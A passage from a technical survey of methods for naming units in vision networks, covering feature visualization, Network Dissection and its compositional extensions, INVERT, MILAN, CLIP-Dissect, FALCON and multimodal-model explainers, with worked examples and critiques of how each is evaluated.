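where h gives the activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the image close to the photograph as far as that layer is concerned, so the program exaggerates what is already there. One photograph of a barber shop had been classified as a truck, and the altered version made it clear that a wrinkled curtain resembled the side of a truck.

For class outputs, the altered photographs pass the layer-by-layer check, since their activations were more similar to those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to one another. It is less clear whether they help people. In a test on photographs that strongly activated a unit but differed from its top exemplars, participants chose correctly 58.4 percent of the time with altered photographs, 55.9 percent with exemplars and 50.3 percent with neither. The paper reports a statistically significant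 benefit, but the difference between altered photographs and exemplars is only 2.5 points, with standard errors of about 5 points.

Another risk is that the program can push a photograph toward almost anything. Starting from a photograph of an iguana, it produced features of a school bus, even though the iguana had strongly inhibited the "school bus" output. The method therefore also maps the regions that contributed to the original activation and hides changes outside them.

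### Images constrained by photographs or by a generator

Another way to get realistic pictures is to take more information from real ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image until the distributions of its activations in several layers match those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are patches that activate it strongly, and *VITAL* also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that grass behind a bird should not end up in a picture for a beak detector.

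The images are much easier to recognize. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to classify images made for the classes of a ResNet-50. It identified the intended class for 67 percent of their images and 13 percent of MACO's, compared with 69 percent of real photographs. But a method that copies the statistics of exemplars can also copy their biases. If all the reference patches for neuron 136 show snow, the synthesized image will very likely show snow too, and the weighting removes only what doesn't contribute to the activation.

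A generative model offers a stronger constraint. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used a generator trained to produce realistic images and adjusted the generator's input instead of the pixels, so every candidate was an image the generator could produce. The results looked almost real. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both object that this makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. For example, a generator trained on photographs may add branches whenever it produces a bird, which brings back the co-occurrence that synthesis was supposed to remove.

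More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) leaves the image generator Stable Diffusion unchanged and searches for a text prompt whose images strongly activate the chosen neuron. The search yields words as well as a picture, but the neuron may be responding to something Stable Diffusion added that the prompt doesn't mention.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to diffusion models themselves, using SAE directions as units. These models work on a compressed version of the image, so the method optimizes that version, adding noise to match the stage of generation at which the unit is active. Because the generator is also the network under study, it matters less which of the two a feature in the picture comes from. The paper argues that the method gives evidence about what activates a unit, which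 steering does not.

### Someone still has to supply the word

All these methods except the prompt search in *DEXTER* end with a picture, which still has to be named. Görgün and colleagues tested this step by asking 58 people to describe synthesized images in a word or short phrase, without telling them the class. They then used a language model to measure how similar each description was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for *VITAL* than for the other methods. They could score the descriptions this way because the units were class outputs, whose correct names are known. Units inside the network have no known correct names, so Görgün and colleagues looked at the images and wrote down the likely meanings themselves, such as the stripes of a zebra.

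People can also leave out part of what a picture shows when they label it. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* presented varied images for neuron 4e:55 that contained cats, foxes and cars, but the label in *Zoom In* three years later omitted the foxes.

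## How does comparison with labeled images give a unit a name?

Another method starts with words, using photographs in which people have already outlined and named what they saw. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, and Ramaswamy and colleagues later used it to label the same neurons with two datasets.

The photographs come from Broden, a collection that combines five existing datasets. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, reports that it has 63,305 images. The concept vocabulary has 1,197 entries, including 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colors. These counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scenes and textures apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's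 leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

### From activation map to name

Network Dissection takes six steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image, estimating the values between the original positions.
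4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold as active.
5. For each concept, compare the active pixels with the pixels that have that label.
6. Give the unit the concept with the best score, as long as the score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels that are both active and labeled) / (pixels that are active, labeled or both)

The program adds up the pixels over all the images before dividing. For each concept, it uses only images that have some label of the same kind, such as a texture label.

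Suppose there are 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in all, and about 50,000 of those pixels are active. Lamps cover 40,000 pixels, and 20,000 of those are active. The union is 50,000 + 40,000 − 20,000 = 70,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 70,000, or about 0.29.

A much smaller overlap would still give the unit the name "lamp". With 3,500 shared pixels, the union is 86,500 and the IoU is just above the cutoff of 0.04. 93 percent of the active pixels then lie outside the lamps, and 91 percent of the lamp pixels don't activate the unit. This overlap is well above chance, since 50,000 randomly scattered pixels would share only about 200 with the lamps, but it shows that a unit can pass the cutoff while responding mostly to something else. Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stays stable under other cutoffs, which supports comparisons between networks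 but doesn't make any particular name more reliable.

The fixed threshold also lowers the scores of large concepts. If sky covers a tenth of all pixels and every active pixel is sky, the IoU is 50,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.05. A color that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't reach 0.04, however reliably the unit detects it.

### Which concepts appear in which layers

To check the names, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version trained to recognize places. They limited the check to units for which people had written a description that other raters accepted. New raters then looked at 15 strongly activating images with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether a label described most of them. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also sorted these units by kind of concept:

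| Layer | Colors and textures | Materials and parts | Objects and scenes | Program's labels accepted | People's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 26 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 108 | 15 | 124 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 91 | 26 | 141 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 35 | 24 | 135 | 71% | 91% |

Units mostly detect colors and textures in the first layer and objects and scenes in the last. The program's names were worst in the first layer, where Broden had suitable words for only a minority of the units. Even the 71 percent in the last layer is generous, because the raters saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly.

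Another result suggests that the names reflect what a network has learned. Bau and colleagues examined a network that had learned to add color to gray photographs. Its input had never contained color, and they found almost no units that detected it.

### Whether neurons are better than other directions

Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether individual neurons match concepts better than other directions in activation space do. They applied a random rotation to the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 new ones, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. It should have stayed about the same if neurons matched concepts no better than other directions. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

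The rotation removes most of the network's nameable units without reducing its ability to classify images. If f(x) is the original list of activations and Q is the rotation, the later layers receive Qf(x), and multiplying by the reverse rotation recovers f(x) exactly. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a network can learn to undo the rotation. After they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotated activations and 51.9 percent with the original ones.

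This seems to conflict with Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that people saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT about as often as in those for neurons. This may be partly because top examples are a weak test. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated unit for which the images that most strongly activate it consistently contain heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads.

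The advantage of neurons also depends on the design of the layer. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) attribute it to the ReLU, an operation that sets each neuron's negative values to zero. The ReLU acts on every neuron separately, so it treats the neurons' own axes differently from other directions. When the team repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, the number of named units again fell. When they removed the ReLU from the outputs of the network's blocks, rotation no longer changed the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a ReLU at that point, rotation increased it. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer named units even before rotation.

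None of this counts against sparse autoencoders, because they learn their directions from the activations, whereas a random rotation is not designed to find meaningful directions.

### Names made of several words

A single word is often too narrow to describe a unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combines Broden's words with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in a scene classifier received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Network Dissection had named another unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields. The unit detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the best single-word match.

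Mu and Andreas used a beam search because there are too many possible formulas to try them all. The search starts with the ten best single words, combines each with every other word, keeps the ten best results and repeats. Across the 512 units they examined, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one word to 0.099 with up to ten, a gain of 68 percent.

That gain is less impressive than it sounds. The best score can't fall when longer formulas are available, because the shorter ones are still allowed. It is also easy to raise a low score. Suppose someone adds a new concept with OR, and it doesn't overlap with the concepts already in the formula. If i of its pixels are active and e are not, the score changes from I/U to

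(I + i) / (U + e)

which is higher whenever i/e is greater than I/U. For a unit with an IoU of 0.059, a concept helps even if it has 16 inactive pixels for every active one. Some terms in a long formula may therefore describe very little of what the unit does. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that adding terms can raise the IoU artificially.

Beam search can also miss better formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a method that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula of a given length. When concepts could overlap, 10 to 40 percent of the formulas from beam search were not the highest-scoring ones.

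Formulas are most useful for showing whether a unit's concepts belong together. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69 percent described a meaningful combination. The other 31 percent of the units were polysemantic.

These figures cover only the strongest 0.5 percent of activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to weaker ones with clustered compositional explanations, which give each of five activation ranges its own formula. A faster search made this practical by cutting the time per formula from about an hour to less than two minutes. When they counted a unit as polysemantic if it had unrelated labels anywhere in the five ranges, the share of polysemantic units rose to about 85 percent. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. They caution that judging whether labels are related is subjective.

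The researchers also found that the method can produce a name when there is nothing to describe. In the lowest range, it gave most units formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". When they ran it on untrained networks, it gave every range labels like these. In the trained network, 93 percent of the lowest ranges and 37 percent of the next lowest had such default labels, but almost none of the top three did.

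The default labels had some of the highest scores. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest activation range and 0.09 in the highest. This is probably because weak activations and common colors both cover much of each image, so they overlap a lot by chance. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what an untrained network would score in the same range.

### Labels for whole images

Outlining objects by hand is slow, and comparing outlines requires a unit with an activation map. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that replaces the outlines with a list of which images contain each concept. It also reduces each unit's activation to one number per image, so the unit doesn't need an activation map.

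The score, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it. Suppose two images with dogs have activations of 5 and 3, and three without dogs have activations of 4, 1 and 0. Pairing each dog image with each of the others gives six pairs. The dog image has the higher activation in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. INVERT searches for the word or formula with the highest AUC.

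Unlike IoU, AUC uses the order of all the activations and needs no threshold. But it favors rare concepts, because a unit can easily rank a few very similar images near the top. For one unit in ResNet-18, the best formula with three terms was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3 percent of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover at least 1 percent, the best formula was a broader one about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. Both formulas may be accurate, and which one the unit gets depends on the minimum coverage the researcher sets.

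INVERT also includes a significance test, which checks whether images with the concept activate the unit differently from images without it. The test can reveal that a label fits no better than chance. But it is easy for the winning label to pass, because the program has already picked the best of more than a thousand candidates.

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on class outputs, whose correct names are known. It found the right name for 73 to 87 percent of the outputs of three ImageNet classifiers, compared with about 19 to 20 percent for Network Dissection. The test was hard for Network Dissection because a class output has no activation map and the only available outlines were rectangular boxes. On two networks that label individual pixels, both methods were right at least 95 percent of the time.

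Because INVERT drops the outlines, it can't use an object's position. If every photograph of a plane also shows sky, and no other photographs do, "plane" and "sky" have the same AUC. With outlines, a program can check whether the active pixels are on the plane or the sky.

### When the right word is not on the list

If a unit's feature is missing from the concept vocabulary, the unit gets the closest available word or no name at all.

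INVERT named one unit in ResNet-18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues already knew that ImageNet classifiers can come to depend on Chinese-language watermarks, so they added 50 photographs with Chinese text printed over them and 50 with Latin text. INVERT then named the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit also contributed strongly to the output for "carton", so the wrong name had hidden a real flaw in the classifier. Nothing had signaled that the first name was wrong, and the researchers could correct it only because they already suspected the answer.

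Network Dissection labeled an AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person looking at the images could see that these have vertical rails in common, but Broden has no entry for vertical rails. Of the 88 units Mu and Andreas judged meaningful, 28 had formulas like this, where the images had an obvious connection but the words did not. The formula is a useful clue in these cases, but a person has to supply the name.

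Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a unit will score poorly if its concept is absent from Broden. A fixed list is still useful because everyone who uses it gives the same concept the same name, so researchers can compare how many concepts two networks detect. A cutoff also leaves a unit unnamed if it scores too low for every concept on the list, whereas a person asked to describe the unit will usually come up with something.

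The cutoff catches only some of the failures, however. It works when nothing on the list overlaps much with the unit, but a unit that detects horizontal lines can still score well for "crosswalk" because crosswalks contain horizontal lines. The score also doesn't show whether an unnamed unit detects something missing from the list, several things at once or nothing in particular.

Comparisons between networks also depend on the list of concepts. Bau and colleagues found more concepts in networks trained on places than in those trained on ImageNet's objects. They suggest this is because recognizing a place requires detecting several objects. But much of Broden's vocabulary comes from ADE, a dataset of scenes, so the list may also suit the place-trained networks better.

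The annotations can be wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports that, after some experiments gave inconsistent results, a check of a repackaged version of Broden made up of cropped images found 27 concepts with wrong annotations. Dropping them left 143 concepts. The errors may have come from the repackaging, so the original may not have the same share of wrongly annotated concepts.

### Longer lists from segmentation models

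A segmentation model assigns a label to every pixel of an image, so it can replace the people who draw the outlines. Recent versions accept any list of words as labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses one called CAT-Seg. The researcher writes a list of concepts, CAT-Seg marks where each one appears, and the program searches for formulas as before.

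The first test used a scene classifier and photographs that people had already annotated. The scores were similar to those from human outlines, but in the highest activation range, which matters most, only 56 percent of the concepts were the same. Sometimes the difference was trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. In other cases the model was wrong, and it often labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

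The benefit is clearer for networks with a specialized task. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a bird species classifier whose training photographs had no suitable outlines. When they used annotated photographs of ordinary scenes instead, one unit received the label "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The unit presumably activated on pool tables, but the bird photographs contain none, so the label doesn't explain what the unit detects in them. With a custom list of species, colors and body parts, they could use the bird photographs.

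Participants in a 100-person study rated how relevant the labels were to the bird classifier's task on a scale from 1 to 5. Labels from the custom list averaged 4.30, compared with 1.51 for labels from ordinary scenes. A segmentation model with a fixed list scored 2.59 for relevance, but it scored highest on whether its concepts appeared in the active regions (3.83, compared with 3.32 for the custom list). Its labels were often just "bird" or "animal", which are hard to call wrong but don't distinguish one unit from another.

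A researcher can also add words after seeing the first results. One unit in the scene classifier had a label about trade names and brand names, although its images seemed to show shops and shop windows. The dataset had no labels for these, so La Rosa and Gilpin added them to the list. The program then included them in the formula, and the IoU rose. The search leaves out an added word if it fits the unit worse than the existing ones, so a bad guess does little harm.

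The longer list still limits which names a unit can get. CAT-Seg labels each pixel with the most likely word on the list, so an object missing from the list gets the nearest available word before the program analyzes the unit. Someone has to think of the missing word, as Bykov and colleagues did with "Chinese text", and adding it helps only if the segmentation model can find what it describes. La Rosa and Gilpin found units whose images clearly shared a visual pattern, but current segmentation models are poor at outlining patterns.

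## How do captioners and image-text models choose a label?

A captioner is a model that writes a description of an image. It needs no concept vocabulary because it composes its label one word at a time. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) built MILAN, a captioner for naming units. Ordinary captioners were a poor fit because they learn from captions that each describe one whole scene, whereas a unit's label has to describe what certain regions of many images have in common. The team therefore first had to collect descriptions of that kind.

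### What people wrote about 20,000 units

The collection, MILANNOTATIONS, covers about 20,000 units from seven networks: four image classifiers, two image generators and one vision transformer trained without labels. For each unit, the researchers took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was most active. Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote one sentence summarizing everything in the highlighted regions. The researchers warned them that the regions might show several different things. Three workers described each unit, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

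The three often disagreed about wording and sometimes about substance. For one unit in AlexNet, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three descriptions fit a cat's whiskers, but a picket fence should activate the unit only if the second one is right.

### Why "objects" doesn't win

MILAN's captioner learns from these descriptions to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person shown the exemplars E would write the description d. A frozen ImageNet classifier turns each of the 15 images into a list of numbers, using only the highlighted region. A second network generates the description from these lists.

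Choosing the most probable description would favor vague ones, since "objects" is rarely wrong. MILAN therefore includes a small language model that learns only from the text of the descriptions and never receives an image. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit at all. The best label is the one that maximizes

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

which is high when the exemplars make a description much more likely than it usually is. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues found that subtracting the whole second term produced clumsy phrases, because it penalizes common words such as "the". They multiply the term by 0.2 and apply the score only to 50 candidates that the captioner already considers probable.

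Suppose the exemplars show the noses of dogs. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | Full subtraction | Second term × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| dog noses | 0.08 | 0.0005 | 5.1 | −1.0 |
| noses dog wet | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 6.9 | −6.0 |

The captioner alone would choose "objects". With full subtraction, the label would be the garbled phrase, which is improbable here but even more improbable elsewhere. With the weaker subtraction, the label is "dog noses".

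### How well MILAN matches people

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how closely MILAN's labels matched the human descriptions. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning, and gives identical texts a score of 1. They held out one classifier at a time and trained MILAN on the other networks. Its labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the captioner without the second term. The second term raised the score on all four classifiers, though by only 0.01 on one.

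The human annotators agreed with one another less than this, at 0.17 to 0.27. This doesn't mean MILAN is better than a person at naming units, because its labels were shorter, with an average of 2.7 words compared with 4.5 for the human ones. A short, typical phrase can be closer to three differing descriptions than they are to each other.

Further tests checked how well MILAN copes with units unlike those it learned from:

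| Trained on units from | Tested on units from | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| One network (90% of its units) | The same network (the other 10%) | 0.28–0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on places | 0.30 |
| Networks trained on places | Networks trained on ImageNet | 0.33 |
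| Classifiers | Image generators | 0.34 |
| Image generators | Classifiers | 0.27 |

The researchers regard these scores as a sanity check and argue that labels should be judged by their usefulness. In one test, they trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner. On new photographs with random names in the corner, its accuracy was only 58.8 percent. MILAN gave 300 of the 1,024 units they examined a label containing "text", "word" or "letter". Setting 13 of these units to zero raised accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas applying the same procedure to all units raised it by less than 1 point. The researchers used the misleading photographs to decide how many units to set to zero. When they chose the number without using those photographs, the gain was 3.1 points. This is better evidence than a BERTScore that the labels pick out the right units,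 at least for a feature as distinctive as printed text.

The failures are harder to notice. For a unit where people saw yellow and green animals, food and instruments, MILAN's label was "Noodle dishes". The label for another unit, which responded to dog faces and cupcakes, left out the cupcakes. A third unit was labeled "Athletes", although the highlighted regions showed the crowd, not the players. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024), which describes a variant of MILAN with a different attention mechanism, shows a unit whose exemplars include the tops of buildings and part of a pizza. MILAN labeled it "Roofs and roofs", and MAMI labeled it "Pizza and roofs".

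Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) built a newer captioner, DeViL, by training a translator that turns features from an existing image network into a prompt for an existing language model. They keep both models fixed and train only the translator. They usually train it on captioned photographs from the web, but they also trained it on MILANNOTATIONS to compare DeViL with MILAN. Averaged over the 13 generalization tests, the BERTScores were 0.382 for DeViL, 0.381 for ClipCap, a general captioner with a similar design, and 0.362 for MILAN. Dani and colleagues note that the margins are small, although DeViL's lead over ClipCap was clearer on other measures of caption quality. The result suggests that a language model trained on ordinary text helps a little, and that a captioner designed for explaining networks has little advantage here over a general one.

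### Matching a unit with a typed word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, return to a concept vocabulary but do without human annotations. They rely on CLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers that can be multiplied together to give a similarity. Their method takes three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every image in the probing dataset and every word in the vocabulary. This gives a matrix P with a row for each image and a column for each word.
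2. Record the unit's average activation on each image, which gives a vector q with one number per image.
3. Give the unit the word whose column best matches q.

Suppose a unit's activations on three images are 9, 7 and 0. If the column for "dog" is 0.30, 0.28 and 0.15, and the column for "snow" is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.31, then "dog" is the better match.

The choice of matching function matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the class outputs of a ResNet-50, with the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary. Cosine similarity, an obvious way to compare two vectors, found the right name for only 15.9 percent of the outputs, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best function, SoftWPMI, found it for 95 percent:

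score(t) = Σᵢ log[1 + wᵢ(p(t | xᵢ) − 1)] − log p(t)

The sum covers the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly. The term p(t | xᵢ) is the probability, out of all the words, that CLIP assigns to word t for image xᵢ. The weight wᵢ falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth. A word with zero probability for the strongest image therefore contributes log 0.002, a large but finite penalty, so one odd exemplar can't rule out a good word. The last term serves the same purpose as MILAN's. It measures how well the word fits the exemplars of all the units in the layer, so a word that fits every unit gains little.

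Adding a word to CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary takes one line in a text file, whereas Network Dissection needs someone to outline the concept in thousands of photographs. The default vocabulary is the 20,000 most common English words, and the probing dataset can be any collection of unlabeled images. CLIP-Dissect labeled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

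The program can even label an output with something that appears in none of the example images. Using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no dogs or birds, it correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed outputs and 22 of 59 bird outputs. It identified a heron output from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which presumably resembled a heron slightly more than the other images did.

A typed vocabulary still has to contain the right word. When Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels of class outputs with the true class names, the average similarity in meaning was 0.42 with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with the class names. But longer lists don't always help. In later work on weighted sums of concepts, they got slightly better predictions from 8,438 selected terms than from the 20,000 common words, perhaps because the longer list lacked some precise names.

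For units inside the network, crowdworkers rated how well labels matched the ten images that activated each unit most strongly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the program's labels averaged 3.57 and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61. The matching score can also help identify bad labels. Two evaluators separately rated labels, with 1 meaning a good match and 0 a poor one. Labels with matching scores above a chosen cutoff averaged at least 0.75, and those below it averaged 0.53. The cutoff is a rough filter, because the evaluators still accepted many of the labels below it.

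### Removing words that fit the wrong images

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, which looks for contrasting images that could show that a label is too broad. FALCON first crops each exemplar to the region that most affects the unit. It then uses CLIP to find the five captions closest to each crop in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web images. It splits the captions into words and scores each word by how closely the captions containing it match the crops, averaged over all the exemplars.

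Next, FALCON searches for images that activate the layer's other units much as the exemplars do but barely activate the unit being named. It discards any word that also describes these images. For one unit, the best-scoring words included "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" (a breed with a coat like a mop) and "corded". The contrasting images also showed white dogs, so FALCON removed "white" and "dog".

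This shows that being a white dog isn't enough to activate the unit, but a dog may still be necessary. If a shaggy rug doesn't activate the unit, "dog" belongs in the label, and the program was wrong to drop it.

People who checked FALCON's words against the images found that most were relevant (precision 0.86) and that few relevant words were missing (recall 0.84). However, FALCON labels only units with more than ten very strong exemplars, roughly 20 percent of units in the networks Kalibhat and colleagues studied. Kopf and colleagues could apply it to only layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18. Many units have no obvious theme; one, for instance, responded to both mushrooms and water towers. Kalibhat and colleagues recommend looking at such units in pairs, because the images that excited two units together generally had more in common than those that excited either one.

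### A weighted sum in place of a word

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and FALCON all start from the strongest activations, so they could miss the dogs that activate neuron 136 less strongly than snow does. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, which are weighted sums of concepts, can include the dogs.

Suppose the label is 3 × dog + 2 × cat. If a photograph has a 0.9 probability of containing a dog and a 0.1 probability of containing a cat, the predicted activation is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.9. If the probabilities are 0.05 for a dog and 0.95 for a cat, it is 2.05. The label therefore predicts a strong response to dogs, a weaker one to cats and almost none to a photograph with neither.

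The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, an image-text model that scores each concept separately. In CLIP-Dissect, the probabilities of all the words for an image add up to 1, but SigLIP can give both "dog" and "snow" a high probability for the same image. Oikarinen and Weng adjust SigLIP's raw similarities to match human labels on ImageNet.

To keep the label short, the program first fits a weighted sum of relatively few concepts, then builds a shorter one from the concepts with the largest weights. It adds one concept at a time and stops when the next would raise the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02, or when there are ten. The SigLIP version used an average of 4.7 concepts for units in the last block of ResNet-50 and 1.8 for those in a vision transformer. The method also accurately described a unit that responded to military ships, aircraft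 and bald eagles, a combination that no single word covers.

But a sum can't express every combination. The "Despair" direction activates only when pills and a frown are both present, so the label 1 × pills + 1 × frown would wrongly predict half the full activation for pills alone.

### What the image-text model can't tell apart

CLIP-Dissect labels a unit by comparing its activations on a set of images with each phrase's CLIP similarities to those images. If two phrases have nearly the same similarities, the program can't reliably choose between them, even if the unit responds to only one of the things they describe. For example, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 differ only in orientation, and adding a phrase for each orientation would help only if CLIP gave those phrases different similarities to the images.

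Oikarinen and Weng found several errors of this kind in the first layer of a ResNet-152. A unit that probably detects stripes was labeled "zebra", and one that probably detects blue was labeled "underwater". Human annotators made the second mistake too, so a captioner trained on their descriptions could learn it. The researchers also expect trouble with specialized images that CLIP doesn't handle well, such as astronomical ones.

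An image-text model can also detect a concept in parts of an image where the network under study does not. Dani and colleagues used DeViL to map where different networks detect "pizza". The CLIP networks responded to the written word in a photograph, but an ImageNet classifier did not. If CLIP is used to label that classifier's units, a photograph of a pizzeria's sign may therefore count as an example of pizza.

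Such errors can go unnoticed, and even earn a high score, if the same model writes and tests a label. Oikarinen and Weng therefore use a different SigLIP model to predict activations from the finished label, but the two models may still be too similar. On ResNet-50, labels based on SigLIP's probabilities had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.377, compared with 0.292 for labels based on human annotations. When a CLIP model made the predictions, the correlations were 0.296 and 0.255. Both fell, probably because CLIP is worse at this task, but the SigLIP labels' lead also shrank by about half, so some of it seems to have come from agreement between the two related SigLIP models.

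### Describing the picture, not the cause

Like INVERT, CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active. One unit in the first layer of the ResNet-152 activated on white backgrounds, and CLIP-Dissect missed this. Highlighting or cropping the active region helps, but MILAN still labeled the crowd "Athletes".

In the 2026 paper *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto found the same weakness in methods that explain a classifier's decisions. An earlier method, which matches the features of the whole image with text in CLIP's space, explained a prediction of "cat" with the word "cushions" because the picture also contained cushions, which dominated the description.

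TEXTER finds the few units that contributed most to the prediction and uses MACO to synthesize an image that activates them. It then chooses the descriptions closest to that image. In an example with a cat, it produced "whisker spots".

The evidence that this works better is mixed. On a ResNet-50, the similarity between the descriptions and the synthesized images was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for the earlier method and 0.205 for descriptions picked at random. But this comparison favors TEXTER, because it chose its descriptions by comparing them with those same images. Its candidates also come from language models that are given the predicted class, so even a randomly picked description can sound like a sensible reason for the prediction.

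### When other methods depend on the label

Errors in labels matter more once researchers use the labels to change a model. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, Kulkarni, Weng (a co-inventor of CLIP-Dissect) and colleagues use CLIP-Dissect to help decide which SAE directions to keep. They treat a direction's best matching score as a measure of how interpretable it is, combine it with a measure of how well the direction steers the model, and replace the worst directions with concepts chosen in advance. They acknowledge as a limitation that the approach depends on how reliably CLIP-Dissect assigns concepts.

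As with Network Dissection, a low score can mean that the right word is missing, so the procedure may discard a direction that detects something real. Kulkarni and colleagues also set individual directions to zero and measured how much this increased the SAE's error in reconstructing the original activations. Among directions that were poor for steering, removing one with a low matching score increased the error about 11 times as much as removing one with a high score. Among directions that were good for steering, the ratio was about three. The directions that CLIP-Dissect is least able to name therefore contribute more to the reconstruction on average, perhaps because they are active on more images.

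The scores also depend on which image-text model computes them. Across seven models, the average score for the same unmodified SAE ranged from 0.154 to 0.220. The modified SAE scored higher than the unmodified one with every model, which supports the comparison. But its new directions were trained to reproduce CLIP's judgments, and all seven models learned to match images with text much as CLIP did, so they could share its mistakes.

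## How well does a multimodal language model name a feature from its images?

A multimodal language model accepts images along with written instructions, so it can do the job of MILAN's captioner without first learning from people's descriptions of units. It can also compare many images in one query. Using such a model as the explainer typically takes five steps:

1. Collect images that activate the unit strongly.
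2. Mark the region where the unit is active, by cropping, masking or adding a heatmap.
3. Add some images that don't activate the unit, called negatives.
4. Ask the model for one short phrase that fits the first group and not the second.
5. Give a model the phrase and some new images, have it predict which ones activate the unit, and compare its answers with the recorded activations.

Few studies take all five steps. Some use no negative examples, some have no region to mark, and some test the label only on the images used to write it.

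### Captions first, then a summary

An explainer that handles only text needs another model to describe the images. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, combined a captioner and a language model in their method, Describe-and-Dissect. It adds crops of the active regions to the probing dataset and selects the images and crops with the highest average activation. The captioner, BLIP, describes each one. GPT-3.5 Turbo then receives only the captions and writes five candidate labels for what most of them have in common.

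To choose among the candidates, the program has Stable Diffusion generate ten images of each and ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the unit. Each candidate gets a place *r* from 1 to 5, depending on how high its best images rank. Its score is

(5 − r) × s

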